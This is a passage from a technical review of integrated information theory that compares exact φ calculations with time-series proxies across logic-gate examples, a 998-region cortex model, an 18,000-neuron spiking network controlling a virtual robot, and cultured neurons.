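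Marshall and colleagues illustrate the rule with four gates in a square. Each gate strongly influences its horizontal neighbour, but there are no vertical connections, so the two rows are separate. If someone grouped each column into one macro unit, the two macro units would influence each other strongly. Two rows that never interact would then appear to form one system, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as making "something out of nothing".

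The rule prevents this because each column has a φs of zero, while a gate on its own has 0.024. A very weak vertical connection, which changes a gate's probability by 0.01, raises a column's φs to 0.005, which is still too low. If the connection changes the probability by 0.25, the column has a higher φs than its gates and qualifies as a candidate unit.

Unlike a complex, a unit only needs a higher φs than anything inside it, because it may well belong to a complex, a larger set whose φs is higher still.

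Further restrictions prevent double counting. No micro unit may belong to two macro units, or belong to one and carry signals between two others. If macro unit 1 influences macro unit 3 only through gates inside macro unit 2, the calculation replaces that indirect route with noise. Gates outside the system may carry signals, but each can do so for only one macro unit.

The test excludes groups that are less integrated than their parts, but it sets no minimum strength for a group whose parts have almost no integrated information. The two AND gates pass with a φs of only 0.005 because each gate alone has zero. Once they count as a single unit, no cut can reach the weak connection between them, and φs rises to 0.788 by the 2023 measure.

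### Causal emergence

Causal emergence is the idea that a coarser level can have more causal power than a finer one. It goes against a common assumption that the finest description of a system already contains all of its causes, so coarser descriptions are only convenient summaries.

The first mathematical version, from 2013, used effective information, which is how many bits the current state provides about the next when the system is set to each of its states equally often. For the two AND gates at *p* = 0.05, effective information is 0.708 bits at the micro level and 0.749 bits for the macro unit that is ON only when both gates are ON. *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence*, an essay by one of the theory's originators, explains that relationships between macro states are less noisy, even though the macro level is fully reducible to the micro level.

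Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, extended the comparison from effective information to integrated information, which adds requirements such as the causal power of a system's parts. They found that integrated information can also peak at a macro level, as it did in small neuron-like systems whose units were noisy or in which several different pasts led to the same present.

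The two AND gates show how much the added requirements can matter. Their effective information rises by only 0.04 bits when they become one unit. Effective information averages over all states, whereas φs concerns the current one. With both gates OFF, the 2023 measure gives the pair 0.142 ibits of intrinsic information before any cut, and the weakest cut reduces this to a φs of 0.005. Grouping the gates into one unit raises the intrinsic information to 0.788 ibits and removes the cut.

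Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, divide effective information into what each source provides separately and what the sources provide only in combination, which they call synergy. An exclusive-or gate is the standard example, because neither input alone provides any information about the output. For the AND gates, A and B provide 0.271 bits each, and the remaining 0.166 bits are synergy. Grouping the gates into one macro unit leaves only one source, so there is no synergy between sources. Yang and colleagues therefore describe causal emergence as a kind of compression, in which coarse-graining absorbs dependencies between micro variables into a macro variable.

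They also apply their method to systems with unknown rules by training a neural network to predict the system and then intervening on the network. They tested this on air pollution at different measuring stations. They cite NIS+, related software that learns a system's dynamics and searches for the coarse-graining with the highest effective information. Such tools could make the search for a level practical in large brain models.

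A level with high effective information need not have a high φs, however. When both AND gates are OFF, the revised φs is higher for the macro unit that is OFF only when both gates are OFF than for the alternative. Yet that unit's effective information is 0.095 bits, compared with 0.749 for the alternative. Someone who used effective information to find the level that IIT selects would therefore choose the wrong macro unit, even in this smallest possible example.

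Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to researchers' different purposes. Other researchers look for levels that improve prediction, simplify a description, or work without reference to finer detail. One approach, modelled on computer software, yields a hierarchy of nested, self-contained processes. Several levels can be useful at once for those purposes. IIT requires a single level because it identifies the units at that level with the units of an experience.

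### Why IIT allows only one level

Since the exclusion postulate applies to levels as well as borders, a complex made of neurons and a complex made of brain regions cannot share any micro units. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), any set of interacting units divides completely into complexes that don't overlap. Some of them may be enormous and others negligible. Units within a complex can differ in size, so one unit could in principle be a single neuron and another a group of a hundred.

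Its proponents give two main arguments for exclusion. The first is that an experience has definite contents and flows at a definite pace, so there must be a reason why its physical basis has one grain and not another. Having the highest φs is such a reason. The second is that if neurons and the regions they make up both had their own experiences, the causal power of the same micro units would count twice.

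Marshall and colleagues say exclusion also helps IIT explain why individual brains are conscious and nations are not, and why people watching a film at 30 frames per second see motion but not the firing of their own neurons.

None of this shows that only one level can have an experience. Each level could have its own definite experience, and some philosophers accept that several levels may count at once. Double counting would be an error when adding up the causal power in a brain, but it is less obvious that attributing causal power to neurons under one description leaves less to attribute under another.

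The explanation for nations also depends on φs values that nobody has. Exclusion rules out a conscious nation only if its citizens' brains have a higher φs than the nation does. If a future communication network reversed that order, the citizens would stop being separate conscious beings, even though each brain might work exactly as before. IIT's proponents can accept this consequence and regard it as extremely unlikely. Many people would take it as evidence against the exclusion postulate.

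Selecting a maximum also creates abrupt changes. Near the point where two levels have equal φs, a tiny change in a gate's error rate can turn two units into one. φs barely changes, but the maximum number of distinctions falls from three to one, so the corresponding experience would change suddenly even though the gates behave almost exactly as they did before. Proponents could reply that physical systems often change abruptly at a threshold, as water does when it freezes, but freezing changes how the molecules behave.

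### Whether the search has a single answer

The number of possible groupings is enormous. Albantakis and colleagues list candidate units from brain regions down to quarks, and they consider time steps from minutes to microseconds. Even with the constituents fixed, the number of mappings explodes:

| Constituents of one macro unit | Time steps | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gates | 1 | 14 |
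| 2 gates | 2 | 65,534 |
| 4 gates | 1 | 65,534 |
| 4 gates | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |

One must also decide which units to group. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten gates into groups, even before choosing a mapping. The researchers could not search all groupings of the simulated agent's 43 elements, and they acknowledged that some intermediate level might have a higher Φ than the three black boxes. Marshall and colleagues likewise claim only that the best macro system in their four-gate example has a φs of at least 1.004.

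Building units in stages makes the search smaller. If four gates first form two intermediate units, the final unit has only 14 mappings of its own instead of 65,534. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that large complexes depend on such hierarchies, which are common in biology. They also distinguish what determines the right level from what anyone can calculate, and expect the theory to give only rough guidance in practice. This distinction is a fair reply to the objection that no right level exists, but it doesn't help someone find that level in a simulation of a million neurons.

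Ties are a more serious difficulty because a complex must have a strictly higher φs than every set that overlaps it. If two overlapping sets share the highest value, neither qualifies. This happens at the micro level of the eight-gate example, where the sets with the top value of 0.135 are mirror images of one another and share gates. The macro system resolves the tie because it has a higher value than any of them, but there is no guarantee that a coarser level will always resolve a tie.

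Exact ties are unlikely in a living brain, where no two neurons are identical. They are much more likely in a simulation, because programmers often give thousands of model neurons the same parameters and regular connections. Small random differences would break the ties, but the winner would then depend on the random numbers.

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ is not well defined for general physical systems. If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, every physical system should have exactly one value of Φ. But physics often describes the world with continuous quantities, which the algorithm for Φ cannot handle directly. Different ways of dividing these quantities into discrete states can give different values, and the physics gives no reason to prefer one.

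*Intrinsic units* gives a partial answer. Marshall and colleagues argue that the finest units must have exactly two states, because a unit with more would need an internal mechanism to distinguish them and so would not be the finest. If nature consists of such units, there is one complete micro matrix, and the matrix for every coarser level can be derived from it by fixed steps. They also say that the matrix does not describe an underlying physical thing, because causal power is all there is.

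A definition cannot settle whether nature has two-state units at its finest level, which is a question for physics. Marshall and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody will have the complete micro matrix of a real system. In a simulation, the program fixes the target's finest level, but the host's logic gates consist of transistors, which consist of atoms, so a calculation that starts from the gates already starts at a macro level.

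## Measuring populations in a 998-region model of the cortex

A population model of the brain gives each region one variable, the average activity of its neurons. The modeller estimates the connections between regions from brain scans and leaves out everything inside a region, such as single spikes and local circuits. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate a whole cortex. The regions serve as the units, whether or not they would qualify as macro units in IIT.

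φs cannot be computed exactly for such a model. Even if each of the 998 regions had only two states, the transition probability matrix would have about 10³⁰⁰ rows. IIT's algorithm also cannot handle unbounded continuous activity.

Researchers use time-series measures instead. Mediano, Seth and Barrett point out that φs concerns which earlier states could have led to the current one, whereas a time-series measure concerns which ones usually do. *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* describes the values computed so far as proxies for IIT's quantities, not approximations. Unlike an approximation, a proxy does not necessarily get closer to the exact value with more computing.

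A proxy is still useful to someone who treats integration only as an indicator of consciousness, a position the same paper calls weak IIT.

### Six ways to compare a whole with its parts

In the formulas below, X and X′ are the earlier and later states of the whole system, and M and M′ are the earlier and later states of one part. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state, measured in bits. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one state reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all the parts.

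- Whole-minus-sum integrated information: ΦWMS = I(X; X′) − Σ I(M; M′). This is the predictive information that remains after subtracting what each part's past reveals about that part's own future.
- Stochastic interaction: Φ̃ = Σ H(M | M′) − H(X | X′). This is how much more uncertain the past becomes when someone looks at each part separately.
- Decoder-based integrated information: Φ* = I(X; X′) − I*, where I* is the information someone could still extract with a model that ignores all influences between parts.
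- Geometric integrated information: ΦG = min D(p‖q). Here p is the system's actual distribution of earlier and later states, q is any distribution in which no part's future depends on another part's past, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q describes p.
- Integrated synergy: ψ = I(X; X′) − I∪, where I∪ is the information about the system's future that one can get from the parts without combining them.
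- Causal density: CD is the average of I(Mᵢ; Mⱼ′ | all parts except Mᵢ) over all ordered pairs of parts. It measures how much one part's past improves the prediction of another part's future once everything else is known.

Two tiny systems show how the first formula works. In the first, units A and B copy each other without errors, and all four joint states are equally common. The pair's earlier state determines its later state, so it provides 2 bits of information about it. A's next state depends only on B, so A's past provides 0 bits about it, and the same holds for B. ΦWMS is therefore 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits.

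In the second system, A and B always agree, and each keeps its state. Across many runs, both units are ON in half and OFF in the other half. The pair's earlier state provides 1 bit about its later state. But each unit's past also provides 1 bit about its own future, so ΦWMS is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

The value is negative entirely because the two units are correlated in the recording. Both carry the same bit, and the formula subtracts it twice. If an experimenter set the pair to all four joint states equally often, ΦWMS would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, a sensible value for two units that don't interact.

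Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggest reading ΦWMS as net synergy, the information that the parts provide only in combination minus the information that they duplicate. A positive value shows that the whole predicts its future better than the parts do, but a negative value doesn't rule out real interaction, because duplication can hide it. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) proposes a correction that adds the duplicated information back once. The corrected measure, now known as ΦR, is 0 for the agreeing pair and still 2 for the copying pair.

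The other measures never go below zero, but they disagree about the copying pair. The following values are hand calculations from the published formulas, in bits:

| Measure | A and B copy each other | A and B agree and keep their states |
|---|---|---|
| ΦWMS | 2 | −1 |
| Φ̃ | 2 | 0 |
| Φ* | 2 | 0 |
| ΦG | 1 | 0 |
| ψ | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| CD | 1 | 0 |

ΦG is 1 rather than higher because q can keep a correlation between the units' later states. The value of ψ depends on how duplicated information is defined, and researchers don't agree on a definition. Under one definition, the two units provide separate bits about the future and no synergistic information, so ψ is 0. Under a simpler definition, often used for continuous data, ψ is 1.

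The same value can also come from very different systems. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes three pairs of units with a ΦWMS of exactly 1 bit. In one pair, the second unit copies the first, so one bit passes from the first to the second. In another, the first unit becomes the exclusive-or of both, which is ON if exactly one of them was ON. In the last, both units change at random, except that an odd number of ON units stays odd and an even number stays even, so the pair preserves a bit that neither unit holds alone. The researchers conclude that the various measures capture different properties rather than estimating the same one.

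Exact and time-series measures can rank systems in opposite orders. According to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, under the 2023 version of IIT the mutually copying pair is more integrated than a pair made of an AND gate and an exclusive-or gate. The paper's synergy measure reverses that order, which its author finds more natural because the two different gates interact in a more varied way.

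### How the measures respond to coupling and shared noise

In Mediano, Seth and Barrett's comparison, each node's next value was a weighted sum of the current values plus random noise. They varied the strength of the connections (the coupling) and the correlation *c* between the noise at different nodes. As *c* approaches 1, the nodes become copies of one another, so a good measure of integration should fall to zero.

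They began with two nodes, each influencing itself and the other equally. The next table gives values in bits, calculated by hand from their formulas for a coupling of 0.4. The values follow the trends in their plots.

| Measure | Independent noise (*c* = 0) | Mostly shared noise (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ΦWMS | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Φ̃ | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Φ* | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| ΦG | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ψ | 0.28 | 0.02 |
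| CD | 0.15 | 0.02 |

As shared noise increases, only Φ*, ψ and CD fall towards zero, as they should. They also rise with stronger coupling. ΦG responds to coupling but not to shared noise. ΦWMS becomes negative once *c* exceeds about 0.15. Φ̃ grows without limit because it equals ΦWMS plus the mutual information between the parts at a single moment, which shared noise increases. A brain region that sends the same fluctuating signal to two others could therefore raise their Φ̃ even if those two regions never influenced each other.

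Some of these trends changed in an eight-node network that a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by selection, had optimised for high ΦWMS. With shared noise, ψ rose slightly instead of falling, ΦG also rose, and ΦWMS no longer became negative. Results from two nodes are evidently a poor guide to how a measure behaves on eight, let alone 998.

They then compared six wiring patterns with independent noise, scaling the connections so that every network was equally close to instability. A one-way ring ranked first on ΦWMS, Φ*, ΦG and ψ, and the optimised network with weighted connections ranked first on Φ̃ and CD. A fully connected network ranked last on all six measures because its nodes were highly correlated. The rankings were thus more consistent across measures than the values were.

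A plain ring ranked above the more brain-like designs in that order, contrary to the expectation that complicated wiring would score high. Network scientists use a small-world index to identify networks that, like brains, combine dense local clusters with short paths between distant nodes. The ranking by this index correlated at about −0.4 with the rankings by ΦG, Φ* and ψ.

The researchers averaged results over 50 random networks for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. Every measure except ΦG was highest at an intermediate density. This fits the idea of a balance between integration and independence, although part of the decline at high densities came from the scaling, which weakened each connection as the number of connections grew.

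Mediano, Seth and Barrett recommend Φ*, ψ and CD for further work, and call the behaviour of ΦWMS erratic. The measures disagreed even though the researchers used the same cuts for all of them, dividing eight nodes into two groups of four in every possible way. Researchers who use the original definitions cut their systems differently, so values from separate studies may differ for that reason too.

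### The 998 regions

The number of possible cuts is the main obstacle for a network as large as the cortex. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to divide 1,000 nodes into two equal halves. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, avoid searching through possible cuts by using only the finest partition, in which each node is its own part. A network of any size has exactly one such partition.

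They applied this to a published map of the human cortex. The map was made with diffusion spectrum imaging, a scan that traces nerve fibres from the movement of water. It divides the cortex into 66 anatomical regions, which are subdivided into 998 smaller ones. It has about 28,000 connections, each weighted by the number of fibres. The connections are symmetric, so connected regions influence each other equally strongly.

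In the simulation, each region's next value is the weighted sum of its neighbours' current values plus random noise. A single number, *g*, multiplies all the connections. The model has a stable resting state when *g* is below 1.49, and above that its activity grows without limit. Arsiwalla and Verschure calculated how much more uncertain the past becomes when each region is considered separately, which is Φ̃ with the finest partition.

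For comparison, the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, which preserved their sizes but destroyed the brain's wiring pattern. Φ̃ depends on *g*, so the result is a curve for each network. The curves are indistinguishable when *g* is very small. As *g* increases, Φ̃ becomes higher for the brain's network than for the shuffled one and stays higher up to the limit. The researchers also followed both networks over time at *g* = 1.488, just below the limit, and the gap widened as the activity settled into its resting state.

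The finest partition makes the calculation possible, but the result can't be used to test whether the network is one whole. For a ring of 1,000 two-state units, in which each unit copies its neighbour perfectly and all joint states are equally common, Φ̃ is 1,000 bits with the finest partition. Dividing the ring into two halves cuts only two connections and gives a Φ̃ of 2 bits. Two separate rings of 500 units each also have a Φ̃ of 1,000 bits with the finest partition, although the correct cut, between the two rings, would give zero.

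Arsiwalla and Verschure see it as an advantage that the finest partition gives the highest value, since it captures all the information the network integrates. But IIT depends on the weakest cut, so their value is at best an upper limit on Φ̃ across that cut. A high value shows that the regions depend on one another, but not that the cortex forms a single system. Mediano, Seth and Barrett describe a compromise by Daniel Toker and Friedrich Sommer, who used clustering methods to suggest a few likely weak cuts and could then search networks of hundreds of nodes.

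The comparison with the shuffled network has weaknesses too. It used only one shuffled network, and Arsiwalla and Verschure acknowledge that a more thorough test would use a distribution of them. They also compared the networks at the same *g*, although 1.49 is the stability limit of the brain network only. Φ̃ rises steeply as a network approaches its limit, so if the shuffled network's limit is higher, the brain network may score higher simply because it is closer to instability. The eight-node comparison of six wiring patterns didn't have this problem, because every network was equally far from its limit.

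The formula itself also appears to overstate Φ̃. Arsiwalla and Verschure print the result for eight nodes that all connect to one another:

Φ̃ = 4·log2[(1 − 43*g*²)/(1 − 50*g*² + 49*g*⁴)]

The algebra gives this formula only if the current value of a node without a connection to itself carries no information about that node's next value. But it can carry some, because it is correlated with the current values of the neighbours that influence the node. Including this information makes little difference when the coupling is weak, lowering Φ̃ from 0.70 to 0.67 bits at *g* = 0.1. At *g* = 0.14, just below this network's limit of 1/7, Φ̃ falls from 8.1 to 3.6 bits. The same method produced the curves for the 998 regions, so they are probably least accurate near the limit. The brain's lead might remain after a correction, but its size is uncertain.

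Linearity restricts what the model can show about consciousness. Doubling a disturbance in a linear model doubles the response, and every disturbance dies away to the same resting state. The model therefore has no thresholds, no second stable state and no self-sustaining rhythm, so it cannot reproduce a seizure or the alternation of bursts and silence in dreamless sleep. Whole-brain models with nonlinear regions can reproduce these, and researchers can also stimulate them as they would a patient's brain.

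With linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the uncertainty about the past is also the same for every current state, so a time-series measure gives the model one value at a given *g*, whether its regions are quiet or active. φs, by contrast, depends on the current state. Arsiwalla and Verschure do not claim that their value measures consciousness, and say that integrating information may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

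### Averaging the same activity

Each of the 998 variables is an average over many neurons, and averaging can hide interactions completely. For example, two units that copy each other swap states at every step, so their average stays constant and shows no sign of the exchange that gives the pair its 2 bits.

Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, studied averaging in a system simple enough to solve with equations: random walkers, which are points that take random steps along a line, with springs between neighbours. The forces at the two ends of a spring are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average position, which moves as if there were no springs. As the springs get stronger, a walker's future becomes harder to predict from its own past, but the average remains exactly as predictable.

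With two walkers, ΦWMS and ΦR both rose as the spring got stronger, at least when the researchers looked only a few steps ahead. When they replaced one walker with the average of the two, both measures fell as the spring got stronger. Mixing a coarse variable with a fine one had reversed the relationship between integration and physical interaction. Looking further ahead could also reverse it, even without the average.

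The same could happen with brain recordings. Currents spread through the tissue, so an electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals from many sources. Two electrodes may record something closer to a walker and an average than to two walkers. Liardi, Sas and colleagues warn that such mixing could lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the underlying neurons. In a simulation, researchers at least know which variables are averages and can compute the measure before and after averaging.

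The walkers also complicate claims about causal emergence. One popular criterion compares how well a coarse variable predicts its own future with how well the individual components predict it. In a large group of walkers, the average meets this criterion even without springs, when the walkers don't interact. The researchers suggest that the criterion detects autonomy here, meaning that the average follows its own rule. A region's average activity could likewise look emergent even if its neurons barely interacted.

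Setting the system's states helped separate interaction from correlation. In recordings of two walkers coupled by a spring, the synergistic share of the information fell as the spring got stronger, because the walkers' positions became more alike. When the researchers started the walkers from a distribution with maximum uncertainty, this share rose over short times as the spring got stronger. This supports IIT's requirement for interventions, but it doesn't show that φs is the right quantity to compute from them.

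Besides averaging, a description can be made coarser by leaving out intermediate elements. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (Varley and Hoel, 2021) compares an exclusive-or gate with a circuit of three simpler gates that does the same job. A NAND gate, which is OFF only if both inputs are ON, and an OR gate each receive both inputs, and an AND gate combines their outputs. With the same random inputs, the mutual information between past and future is 2.5 bits for the circuit and 1 bit for the single gate. In the circuit, 1.5 bits pass from the inputs to the first two gates, and 1 bit passes from those gates to the last one. The coarser description omits the first two gates and therefore the information they carry.

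This total can never increase at a coarser level if the inputs stay the same. The effective information of the two AND gates in the previous section could rise only because the experimenter set the coarse states equally often, which changes how often each fine state occurs. But the kind of information can shift even when the total falls. Varley and Hoel measure how far the information depends on combinations of units, or synergy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the exclusive-or gate, it rises from 0.52 in the circuit to 0.83 at the coarser level. A measure that increases with synergy could therefore be higher at the coarser level of a machine, while one that increases with the total is higher at the finer level.

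### Why size makes values hard to compare

A value computed with the finest partition tends to grow with the number of parts, because each part adds a term to the sum. Exact φs need not grow with size. In Tanabe's ring of noisy copiers, φs approaches 1 ibit however large the ring becomes. For 1,000 units at the noise level where φs is highest, the finest partition gives a Φ̃ of about 990 bits. Φ̃ would therefore differ hugely between a small ring and a large one, while φs would barely change.

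Dividing by the number of units or by the total information can change the conclusion as well as the scale. In groups of more than two walkers, for example, the synergy between two walkers' positions in predicting the average rose as the springs got stronger, but it fell when Liardi, Sas and colleagues divided it by the total information. Both results are correct, but they concern different quantities, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which one is relevant to integration.

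Size and integration are also related in living tissue. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports on cultures of neurons stimulated during learning sessions. The researchers calculated ΦR between pairs of electrodes and used the resulting network to find a main complex. Larger complexes tended to have higher ΦR values, with a modest average correlation of 0.29, so a rise in ΦR during learning could partly reflect the recruitment of more electrodes.

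Very large systems are also difficult to measure near a critical point, where a small change in coupling shifts the whole system from disordered to collective behaviour. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, calculated a simplified version of φ for infinitely large networks of two-state units. Within one uniform region, φ becomes infinite at the critical point, even though the weakest cut separates only one unit from the rest. When they treated units outside the measured group as random noise, as IIT did at the time, φ could become infinite at a coupling other than the critical one. In a large model, a small error in the estimated coupling or a different treatment of the units outside the measured group could therefore affect φ more than the wiring does.

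*A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a time-series measure that is efficient to calculate for many variables. Faster calculation would allow larger models, but it wouldn't establish a common scale. The same scans can yield a map of 66 cortical regions or 998, so the finest partition would add up either 66 terms or 998 for the same brain.

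## Measuring single neurons in an 18,000-neuron spiking network

A spiking network model has separate variables for every neuron and calculates when each one fires. *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states* (Gamez, 2010) analyses a network of about 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections that controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot. Gamez's doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), describes the calculation step by step. Both works are now mainly of historical interest because they use a 2003 version of Φ.

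The network had 17,544 neurons in ten layers. The largest layer, Vision Input, received red and blue signals from the robot's single eye, and other layers linked these signals to eye movements. Two layers of 25 neurons each, which Gamez named Emotion and Inhibition, controlled whether the network was connected to its eye and muscles. When a blue object came into view, Inhibition became active and cut the connection. The network then tried out eye movements internally until one produced the pattern for a red object, which activated Emotion and restored the connection.

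### A Φ based on connection weights

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns defined the 2003 measure. To calculate Φ for a subset of neurons, one divides it into two parts, A and B, replaces the neurons in A with independent noise sources, and calculates the mutual information between A and B. One then repeats this with B as the noise source and adds the two results. The weakest cut is the one with the lowest total relative to the most information that could cross it, and Φ is the total for that cut. A complex is a subset with a Φ above zero that does not lie inside a larger subset with a higher Φ. The main complex is the one with the highest Φ, and according to the theory at the time, only that part of the system was conscious.

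The formulas need only the connection weights, so they can be applied without running the network. They treat each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise, which leaves out firing thresholds and delays. Gamez also made all negative weights positive, reasoning that an inhibitory connection passes on as much information as an excitatory one. The resulting Φ strictly describes a linear system with similar wiring, and it is the same whether the neurons are firing or silent.

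Φ also depends on how much background noise the analyst assumes. For two neurons that influence each other with a weight of 0.5, the formulas give 10.8 nats in each direction at Gamez's typical noise level of 0.00001 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so Φ is 21.6 nats. At a noise level of 0.001, Φ is 12.4 nats. As the noise approaches zero, Φ grows without limit, whereas the φs of Mayner and colleagues falls to zero.

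### Searching for the main complex

An exhaustive search would have to cover about 10⁸³⁷⁰ combinations, because each neuron can be in part A, part B or neither. Gamez extrapolated from smaller networks that this would take around 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years.

He therefore grew each complex from a single neuron. The program added a connected neuron and kept it if Φ rose. It repeated this until no neuron raised Φ or the subset reached a size limit, which ranged from 50 to 200 neurons. For each subset, it tested only a sample of the possible cuts, in some layers as few as five for each combination of part sizes. The run times he lists for nine of the ten layers add up to about 35 days, though he spread the work over several computers.

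Gamez tested the method on the eight-unit networks that Tononi and Sporns had published. It found the highest-Φ complex for every unit, but identified some false complexes and missed a large complex that contained smaller ones with a higher Φ. He also calculated Φ for whole layers and combinations of layers, up to about 700 neurons, to fill gaps in the results for the robot's network.

| Neurons | Number | Φ |
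|---|---|---|
| Motor Cortex | 400 | 17.9 |
| Motor Cortex and Motor Integration | 425 | 58.7 |
| Inhibition | 25 | 77.3 |
| Emotion | 25 | 79.9 |
| Main complex | 91 | 103 |

The main complex contained all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few neurons from other layers. Size mattered less than wiring, since Motor Cortex had 16 times as many neurons as Inhibition but less than a quarter of its Φ. Inhibition's neurons had strong connections to each other and to other layers, and each had more than 8,000 connections to Vision Input.

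These 91 neurons may not be the true main complex. Gamez mentions in a footnote that some subsets reached a Φ of 129 before they exceeded the size limit and the program discarded them. Sampling the cuts usually overestimates Φ, because the sample may miss the weakest cut, so the 129 is uncertain too. Even so, the search cannot establish which complex has the highest Φ, because it discarded the highest values it found.

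### The predicted conscious states

Gamez treated each firing neuron as a mental state and predicted that it was conscious if it belonged to the main complex. He applied this rule to a recording of about 900 time steps, in which the robot saw a red object, then a blue one, and then ran its internal search. The only main-complex neurons that fired were in Emotion and Inhibition.

Gamez tested what the neurons represented by making a random 20 per cent of an input or motor layer fire at each step and measuring how much information other neurons shared with that layer. None of the neurons that he predicted to be conscious represented colour or eye position. The network would therefore have been conscious without being conscious of anything, although he notes that Tononi's own account of the contents of experience might lead to a different conclusion.

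He also derived predictions from two other theories. One, by the engineer Igor Aleksander, requires neurons that combine sensory signals with signals about the body's movements. It selected the two layers that link colour to eye position and excluded Emotion and Inhibition. A minimal version of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory selected almost the whole network. The robot could not report anything that would favour one theory over another. Gamez points out that a Φ of 103 has no absolute meaning until someone measures Φ in a waking human brain.

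### What later versions would change

The current version of IIT would require a new calculation for every state of the network, including the states of silent neurons. Each calculation would involve both causes and effects, and directional cuts. Even if each neuron had only two states, the transition probability matrix would have about 10⁵²⁸¹ rows. The neurons in Gamez's model also had delays of up to 11 time steps, so the current firing pattern alone would not determine the next one.

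Several complexes in the network overlapped and had similar values of Φ, and Gamez thought it somewhat arbitrary to call only one of them conscious. He suggested that overlapping complexes might belong to the same consciousness, with a border wherever Φ changed sharply. The exclusion postulate would rule this out, even if the highest value were only slightly above the next.

Finally, one would have to show that neurons are the right units by comparing them with finer and coarser ones. For a simulation, one would also have to ask whether the model neurons, which are states of a computer's memory, are units of a physical system at all.

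### Turning spikes into bits

Gamez's Φ did not depend on how he described the firing, but most other measures do. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, but researchers usually divide time into bins and record 1 if the neuron fired at least once in a bin and 0 otherwise.

Bin width determines which influences a measure can detect. Suppose neuron A fires at 12 milliseconds and causes neuron B to fire at 15. With 3-millisecond bins, the two spikes can fall into successive bins, and a measure that compares each bin with the next can detect the influence. With 10-millisecond bins, both spikes fall into the same bin and appear simultaneous. With 1-millisecond bins, two empty bins separate the spikes, and the measure misses the influence unless it also compares bins that are further apart.

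Wide bins also hide how often a neuron fired. When Gamez measured what his neurons represented, he used steps of 10 milliseconds, about as long as each model neuron had to wait after a spike before it could fire again, so a neuron could hardly fire twice in one step. But a living neuron can fire a rapid burst of spikes, and in a 100-millisecond bin the burst looks the same as a single spike.

Measuring a subset also requires deciding how to treat the neurons outside it. Tononi and Sporns's program calculated the activity of the whole network and then extracted the relevant part. Gamez's computers could not handle a matrix with 17,544 rows, so he left out all neurons outside the subset. The two methods gave nearly identical results on small test networks, but those tests left out at most six units.

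### Cultured neurons that learn

Researchers cannot read the connection weights of living neurons from a file. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* reports 27 experiments on 12 cultures of neurons. The researchers used a chip with 26,400 electrodes and could record from up to 1,024 of them at once.

A computer generated two hidden signals, each on or off, and delivered electrical pulses through 32 electrodes. Half the electrodes mostly followed one signal and half mostly followed the other, with some randomness. Each experiment had 100 sessions of 256 trials, one trial per second, and took about 14 hours including rests between sessions. The neurons' responses increasingly distinguished between the hidden signals over the sessions.

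The researchers calculated pairwise ΦR values at seven bin widths from 1 to 64 milliseconds. They used these values as the strengths of the links between electrodes and defined the main complex as the group of electrodes that was hardest to split. For each session, they used the bin width that gave the main complex its highest value.

On average, this value rose in the early sessions and then fell or levelled off, but was still somewhat higher in the last session than in the first. Choosing the highest value can favour overestimates, so the researchers also analysed each bin width separately and found a similar rise and fall each time. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve doesn't depend on one choice of bin width, at least within this range.

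The value had a correlation of 0.89 with Bayesian surprise, which is how far new evidence changes a belief. The researchers estimated this surprise by treating the neurons' responses as beliefs about the hidden signals. The value's average correlation with accuracy, a measure of how well the responses fitted the pulses, was 0.38, and the correlation was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments, so the value was not simply a measure of how well the cultures had learned.

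Part of that correlation may simply reflect how varied the responses were. The researchers calculated both quantities from the same spikes, and both were higher in sessions with more varied responses, so any change that made the responses more varied could have raised both. Pairwise values also miss information that only three or more electrodes provide together. The researchers call their measure a proxy and do not claim that the cultures were conscious.

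### Adding astrocytes

The cultured-network study recorded only electrical spikes, and Gamez's model contained only neurons. Brains also contain astrocytes, cells that do not fire but can strengthen or weaken the connections between neurons. In *Astrocyte-induced positive integrated information in neuroglial ensembles* (2018), Kanakov, Gordleeva and colleagues simulated six neurons, each with its own astrocyte. When the calcium concentration in an astrocyte passed a threshold, the connections it controlled became stronger. At one setting, a connection's strength immediately more than doubled.

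They recorded a 1 for each 0.1-second bin in which a neuron's voltage rose above −40 millivolts, and calculated whole-minus-sum integrated information from these bits. In a randomly connected network, the value was barely above zero when the astrocytes had no effect on the neurons, and much higher when they did. The calculation included no bits for the astrocytes, but a model without them would still have given a different value for the same six neurons.

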